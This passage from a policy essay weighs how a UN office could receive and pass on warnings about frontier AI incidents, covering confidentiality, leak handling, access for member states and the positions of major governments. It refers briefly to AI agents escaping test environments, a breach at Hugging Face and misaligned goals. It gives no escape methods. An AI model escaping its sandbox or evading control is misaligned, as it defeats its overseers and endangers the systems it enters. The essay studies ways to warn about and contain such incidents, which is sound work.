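Canada might object to naming the developer on 3 April. Under the chemical weapons rules, it could refuse consent to release information it had supplied. In aviation, the state leading the investigation controls the release of protected records, and that state would probably also be Canada. WHO's approach works better here because someone outside the host state decides.

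The head of the secretariat should therefore decide, using conditions written into the treaty. Canada could appeal to a panel within five days, and the panel would weigh the benefit of publication against the harm to this and later investigations, as in aviation. An appeal could delay a public summary but should never delay a warning to a state at risk.

Governments may report less if they cannot control what happens to their information. A government that supplies intelligence should keep a permanent veto over disclosure of its sources, since it would otherwise send nothing. The veto should cover only the sources. If an informant reveals that someone has stolen a model, the secretariat can warn other developers about the theft without explaining how it knows.

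Developers would also need a legal promise about how courts could use a report, since the final version would identify what they did wrong. Aviation has such a principle but applies it unevenly. ICAO requires countries to coordinate accident investigations with judicial ones and keep the two separate, but worldwide implementation of this requirement is about 42%, according to a presentation on SKYbrary (2020). An AI treaty could let courts use the published facts and the developer's original logs while protecting confidential interviews. Victims could then still sue, but they would have to obtain the logs from the developer.

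### Should the registry become public?

The scientists who called in October 2026 for an international incident registry also want it to become public eventually. Publication would help the UN's Scientific Panel, which relies on published material, and researchers in countries without a major AI company. It would also let outsiders check whether the body had treated developers from powerful states leniently.

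Many entries in a registry for cyber-capable models would describe software flaws. Most flaws stop being dangerous once they are fixed, which makes it easier to defend publishing them eventually. The methods agents use to escape stay dangerous for longer. An attacker could learn more from a thousand accounts of escapes than from any one of them, even if each looked harmless when the secretariat released it. Developers also train models on public text, so detailed accounts of successful escapes could end up in the training data of later models.

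A developer that expected full publication might also write a shorter and less honest report. It would be safer to publish an entry for every incident on a fixed schedule and keep the sealed files closed. Even when the secretariat postpones a summary, it could list the incident's number and notification date so that the public could count the postponed summaries. The public would then learn the cause of most incidents after 12 months, but might never learn a reporter's name.

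### Can all members have equal access?

Equal access and need-to-know limits can coexist if members have equal rights to a category of information instead of to every document. Every member would get the member report, and any member whose own systems were at risk would also get the relevant parts of the responder file. Ghana would have the same right as the United States, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would not give it.

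There is a strong security argument for limiting the number of readers. If each reader independently has a chance *q* of leaking a file, the chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks it is:

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak would be about 7% with the seven recipients on 4 March and about 78% with 150 governments. The 1% is only an illustration, and real readers differ in how careful they are, but the risk grows quickly with the number of readers. A government could also misuse a flaw without leaking it, by breaking into a rival's hospital computers before the hospitals had installed the repair.

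Need-to-know limits can still be unfair in practice. The secretariat might overlook a small country because nobody knows which software its hospitals use. Each member should therefore be able to ask whether an incident affects it and get an answer within a day. Members would learn of the incident from the member report.

Some governments would also lack a secure place to keep a responder file. The OPCW expects members to protect its information at least as well as comparable secrets of their own, but this gives little protection if a country's own security is weak. The OPCW's procedures for sharing information outside the organisation include granting temporary access and showing a document on a screen during a meeting. An AI body could use the same methods for members with weak security, so that officials could act on a file without storing it.

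### What happens after a leak

The OPCW has detailed procedures for investigating leaks. Its staff record each access to confidential material, and the Director-General must investigate when a member alleges a breach. If the investigation takes more than three months, he should issue a progress report. A commission of 20 people, four from each of the treaty's five regions, can hear disputes between a member and the organisation.

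Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. Former employees who leak can lose money from the organisation's provident fund. In serious cases, the Director-General can waive immunity so that national courts can prosecute. Members should also take legal action, as far as possible, against people or companies responsible for a leak.

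An AI body would need most of these rules, but a leaked software flaw could cause damage within hours. The secretariat should first treat the flaw as public. It would send the full responder file to every member and publish instructions for protecting systems, even if the maker had no repair ready. It could investigate the leak's source afterwards. A reporter's name is harder to protect after a leak, so the secretariat should keep it on paper, apart from the rest of the file, and arrange legal help in advance.

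Developers would probably ask who would compensate them if a trade secret leaked. Under the OPCW annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, and governments would probably insist on the same protection for an AI body. This is another reason to leave trade secrets on the developer's computers whenever investigators can read them there.

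## Are frontier AI incidents a poor fit for the UN?

Critics argue that the UN is too big, too slow and too short of experts to deal with accidents at a few AI companies, and that the most powerful governments would refuse to cooperate. These objections are much stronger against a UN body that investigates or regulates developers than against an office that only passes on warnings and lessons.

### Few developers and many readers

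The United States and China would be responsible for most of the companies with anything to report. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN's Scientific Panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most of the other 191 UN members would mainly read reports rather than file them, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. On this reasoning, Washington and Beijing should talk directly to each other instead. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

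Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, makes a regional version of this argument when she says the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her case is strong on enforcement, because European authorities can fine a company that refuses to give information, while a UN office could only request it.

The best reply is that AI systems developed in a few countries can harm people in others, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed. Similarly, about 100 parties to the nuclear notification convention have no operating nuclear power plant, but they have good reason to be members because fallout crosses borders.

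Supporters of a UN role also cite the UN AI Advisory Body's finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven AI initiatives it sampled in 2024. The body counted 48 of 54 African countries and 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific among them, but none of the 29 in the group that includes Western Europe, Australia and Canada. But these initiatives produced principles and declarations, not warning networks. Australia belonged to at least one of them and still waited 84 days to hear about the breach of its portal. The count shows which countries were missing from the discussions, but it is only indirect evidence of which countries would miss a warning.

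Virkkunen may be right about Europe, but the Act may have a gap there. Its duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and the main model in the Hugging Face breach was for internal research. Her argument also doesn't help countries outside the EU. The small number of developers is a good reason to limit who reads the technical details, but it doesn't justify leaving most countries without warnings.

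### Incidents that unfold in hours

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, while the UN's Global Dialogue meets once a year. Diplomacy on related subjects is even slower. In November 2026, governments postponed the UN's discussion of rules for AI-based weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

Hugging Face's account of the attack supports the critics, because a UN official could have done nothing useful in the hours when the company was defending itself. Clément Delangue, its head, told the Security Council that the company had used AI for its defense. It chose a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

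The former OECD official in IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force as proof that governments can act quickly. Both are awkward examples for supporters of the UN, because small groups of mostly rich countries founded them outside it. The record of international emergency offices is better evidence. After Japan's 2024 earthquake, for example, a warning reached the IAEA in just over an hour. Officials in such offices follow standing rules, so they don't need a meeting to approve each message.

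Procedure was also a small part of the delay in the Australian case. After recording the incident, OpenAI took 29 days to tell the portal's owner. If a UN office had needed another day to pass on the notice, the wait would have grown by about 3%. The slowness of the Dialogue and the Security Council is a convincing reason not to give them this work, but it does not rule out an office with staff on duty and authority to send a warning.

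### Too few experts and too little money

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, put this objection bluntly when he told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that the US government works with frontier laboratories on testing and has set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws. The UN has nothing comparable, and the General Assembly gave its new AI bodies no new money. Even METR's specialists needed AI agents to read most of the records from the Hugging Face breach.

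Passing on a warning takes far fewer people than finding the cause of an incident. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for leave and illness. Two such desks and a few engineers on call would require perhaps 15 people, about half the permanent staff of the IAEA's emergency centre. National AI institutes could lend specialists for harder cases.

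The IPS Journal article also suggests an independent technical body, modelled on the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. The OECD body assesses how well each country complies, and members approve its assessments by "consensus minus one", so no single government can block them. An AI office with the same rule could publish the lessons of an incident even if the host state objected.

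A UN office would need good security as well. OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). The case gives the UN its own reason to want prompt notice of incidents. It is also a reason for caution, because an office that stored descriptions of unrepaired flaws would attract human or AI intruders. Such an office should hold as little of that material as possible.

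For now, the shortage of experts rules out a corps of UN investigators. A warning desk is affordable, but it would need a funder.

### Cyber operations and the non-military limit

When an AI agent breaks into a network, the owner often cannot tell whether it came from a foreign military, a criminal or a company's failed test. Hugging Face did not know for days where the agent in its network had come from. The General Assembly limited the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, so neither body could be sure during the most urgent period that a case was within its mandate. A government could also describe an embarrassing accident as military to keep it off their agendas.

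Russia argues that other UN forums should handle these cases. Its deputy representative, Alexander Repkin, told the Security Council in September 2026 that governments should discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks in the Global Mechanism, a UN forum on information security. For military uses, he pointed to an expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which had adopted a report by consensus that month. РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he also wanted any dialogue on AI to be between states and by consensus.

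The useful part of this proposal is the directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, which was set up by the working group that preceded the Global Mechanism and opened in 2024. An AI warning office could use it from the first day. But the Mechanism is mainly a place for governments to discuss how states behave online, and an AI incident may instead come from a private company's test that went wrong. A dialogue restricted to governments would exclude the people who hold the logs.

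The office could sort cases by victim to get around the military limit. If an AI agent enters a civilian hospital, the office would accept the notice and warn other hospitals without deciding who sent the agent. If an armed force later turned out to be responsible, the hospitals would already have been warned, and governments could take the dispute to the Global Mechanism.

Incident reporting would still not cover accidents inside armed forces. Russia's permanent representative, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that Moscow sees no convincing grounds for further limits on military AI, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Небензя*. The gap is serious because a fault in a general-purpose model may appear first in a military system, but it doesn't justify leaving civilian victims without warnings too.

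### AI is harder to track than uranium

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says that anyone proposing a comprehensive ban must explain how to verify it, and that verification is technically almost impossible. Advanced work may be secret, and the technology often has both civilian and military uses. It also spreads quickly, has many users, and can be part of many other systems.

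This is a strong argument against an AI version of the IAEA's safeguards. Both it and the Advisory Body's own comparison with nuclear energy are much weaker against incident reporting, which starts with an event that someone has noticed.

Few companies develop frontier models, but anyone can run one that a company has released for download. Kozyulin's point about the number of users and the complaint that there are too few developers can therefore both be true. His doubts apply almost fully to released models, and much less to development and testing.

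His doubts also apply to hidden AI incidents, which may leave no trace that other countries can detect, as they can detect radiation from a nuclear accident. A UN list would always give a minimum count of AI incidents, so governments should not treat a short list as proof of safety.

### Engineering failures

Yann LeCun's view that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures is also an argument against involving the UN. If he is right, a few companies need better test environments, and their security teams and national regulators can make sure those get built. A UN debate might even do harm by encouraging governments to treat ordinary software faults as the first signs of catastrophe.

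Delangue partly agrees. He told the Security Council that the breach had shown how "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" can frighten the public, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). But he also asked for stronger international standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents.

The Scientific Panel's analysis partly supports LeCun. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Common Dreams, describes three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July. Better isolation would have removed the third and probably prevented the breach, whatever the model's goal. But Bengio adds that researchers have observed misaligned goals in other cases. This raises questions about training that can't be resolved by strengthening the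 test environment.

Whether LeCun or Bengio is closer to the truth matters a great deal for how fast companies should develop AI. It matters less for incident reporting, because either way other companies can check for the same engineering fault the day after it is reported. LeCun's diagnosis is a reason to report to a technical office that describes faults in plain terms rather than to the Security Council, which would treat the same facts as a question of war and peace.

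### What the United States, China and Russia would accept

The most serious objection is political. A UN body would lose most of its potential reports if the United States stayed out, and neither China nor Russia has promised to report incidents in its own territory.

| Government | UN role it supports | UN role it opposes | Position on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sharing best practices so that countries can build their own capacity | A global regulator or centralised control | Has discussed a direct notification system with China |
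| China | The main role in global AI governance | A system in which major powers protect their technological lead | Supports better emergency response, without a specific promise to report |
| Russia | Consensus talks between governments in specialised forums | The Security Council as the main forum for AI | Would send AI-enabled cyberattacks to the Global Mechanism |

The United States has consistently opposed centralised international control of AI since 2025. At the Security Council that September, Kratsios rejected all attempts by international bodies to establish such control, according to ipress.ua's *США та росія відкинули пропозиції обмежити використання ШІ в озброєнні*, which relays The Telegraph. A year later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, Kratsios told the Council that "a prosperous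 future will not be secured by a global regulator" and advised other countries to regulate for their own people, as the United States would. The US did take part in the Geneva Dialogue in July, but sent a working-level official, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

These statements reject control but not warnings, and the talks with China suggest that the administration sees some value in warnings. However, the notification system the two governments discussed has a high threshold. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have counted as a matter of American or Chinese national security, so neither government would have had to mention it.

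American policy can also change. In 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. A future administration might return to that approach, but nobody designing a reporting system can rely on it.

China's public statements are far more welcoming. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry backed the UN as the main player in global AI governance in September 2026. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, then asked the Council for a consensus-based global governance system as soon as possible, with institutional mechanisms to protect peace and security. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), which relays Politico, reports that he also wanted technical standards and emergency response measures. In November, elbalad.news' *الصين* reports, he again called for a central UN role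 and warned against technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security.

So far, supporting the UN has required little of China. It has not committed to telling other countries when a Chinese company loses control of a model. It is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. China's support would help a reporting resolution pass, but it would not guarantee that Chinese companies report incidents.

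Russia opposes the Security Council's role, but its position is mixed. In September 2025 its deputy representative Dmitry Polyansky called the Council's discussion of AI premature and complained that Western states were overrepresented there. In the same speech, he warned that a race between rival powers to develop AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to ТАСС's *Гонка ИИ может нести экзистенциальный риск для человечества*.

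Russia has since sponsored a resolution supporting the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly's Second Committee approved the resolution on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western governments particularly objected to the resolution's language on sharing technology, and that Russia's deputy representative had stressed the need to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

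Fifteen months before this vote, the Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without one. The change of sponsor and the dispute over technology sharing were enough to divide it over the same two bodies. A clause on incidents could divide it for the same reasons, so a proposal for incident reporting would stand a better chance on its own, with a sponsor that is not a rival of the countries where most developers are based.

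Because of the American position, a compulsory UN system that covers most frontier developers is not feasible for now. A voluntary one is still possible, since some developers want to report. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Council for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new threats. The US government could try to stop companies from using such a system, as it temporarily did with British safety tests.

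### A UN role limited to warnings and lessons

Dividing the work between smaller groups and the UN could avoid many of these problems. Smaller groups of governments with the necessary experts would examine the evidence, such as logs and model behaviour. The groups might include the G7, whose leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents at their June 2026 summit, and the direct channel between the United States and China. A UN office would receive only the information it needed to send short warnings to every country, and would publish lessons later.

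Suppose a developer in a G7 country discovers that its agent has exploited a flaw in software that ports use to schedule ships. The G7 governments study the agent's records and ask the software's maker to fix the flaw. The UN office tells ports in Kenya, Peru and everywhere else to disconnect the scheduling system from the internet, which it can do without the agent's transcript or the developer's name.

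This arrangement would work only if the smaller groups passed on what they knew. Their members might keep quiet to protect a company, or because one government wanted to use the flaw for spying. Countries outside these groups would again depend on the choices of a few. In Barbados, Guterres objected to this kind of inequality, arguing that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

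A rule agreed in advance would reduce the problem. Members of a smaller group could promise to notify the UN office as soon as they had reason to think that a country outside the group was at risk. Any member could send the notice without the others' consent, and the developer and the victim could still contact the office directly, so a group that stayed silent would risk someone else reporting the incident first.

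The United States might refuse even this, fearing that an office set up to send warnings could later start to regulate. The founding resolution could address that fear by barring the office from rating companies, recommending limits on models or ordering inspections, and by requiring a new General Assembly vote to add any of these powers. American officials could then judge the office against their own advice to the Security Council, which was to share best practices and help countries build their capacity at home.
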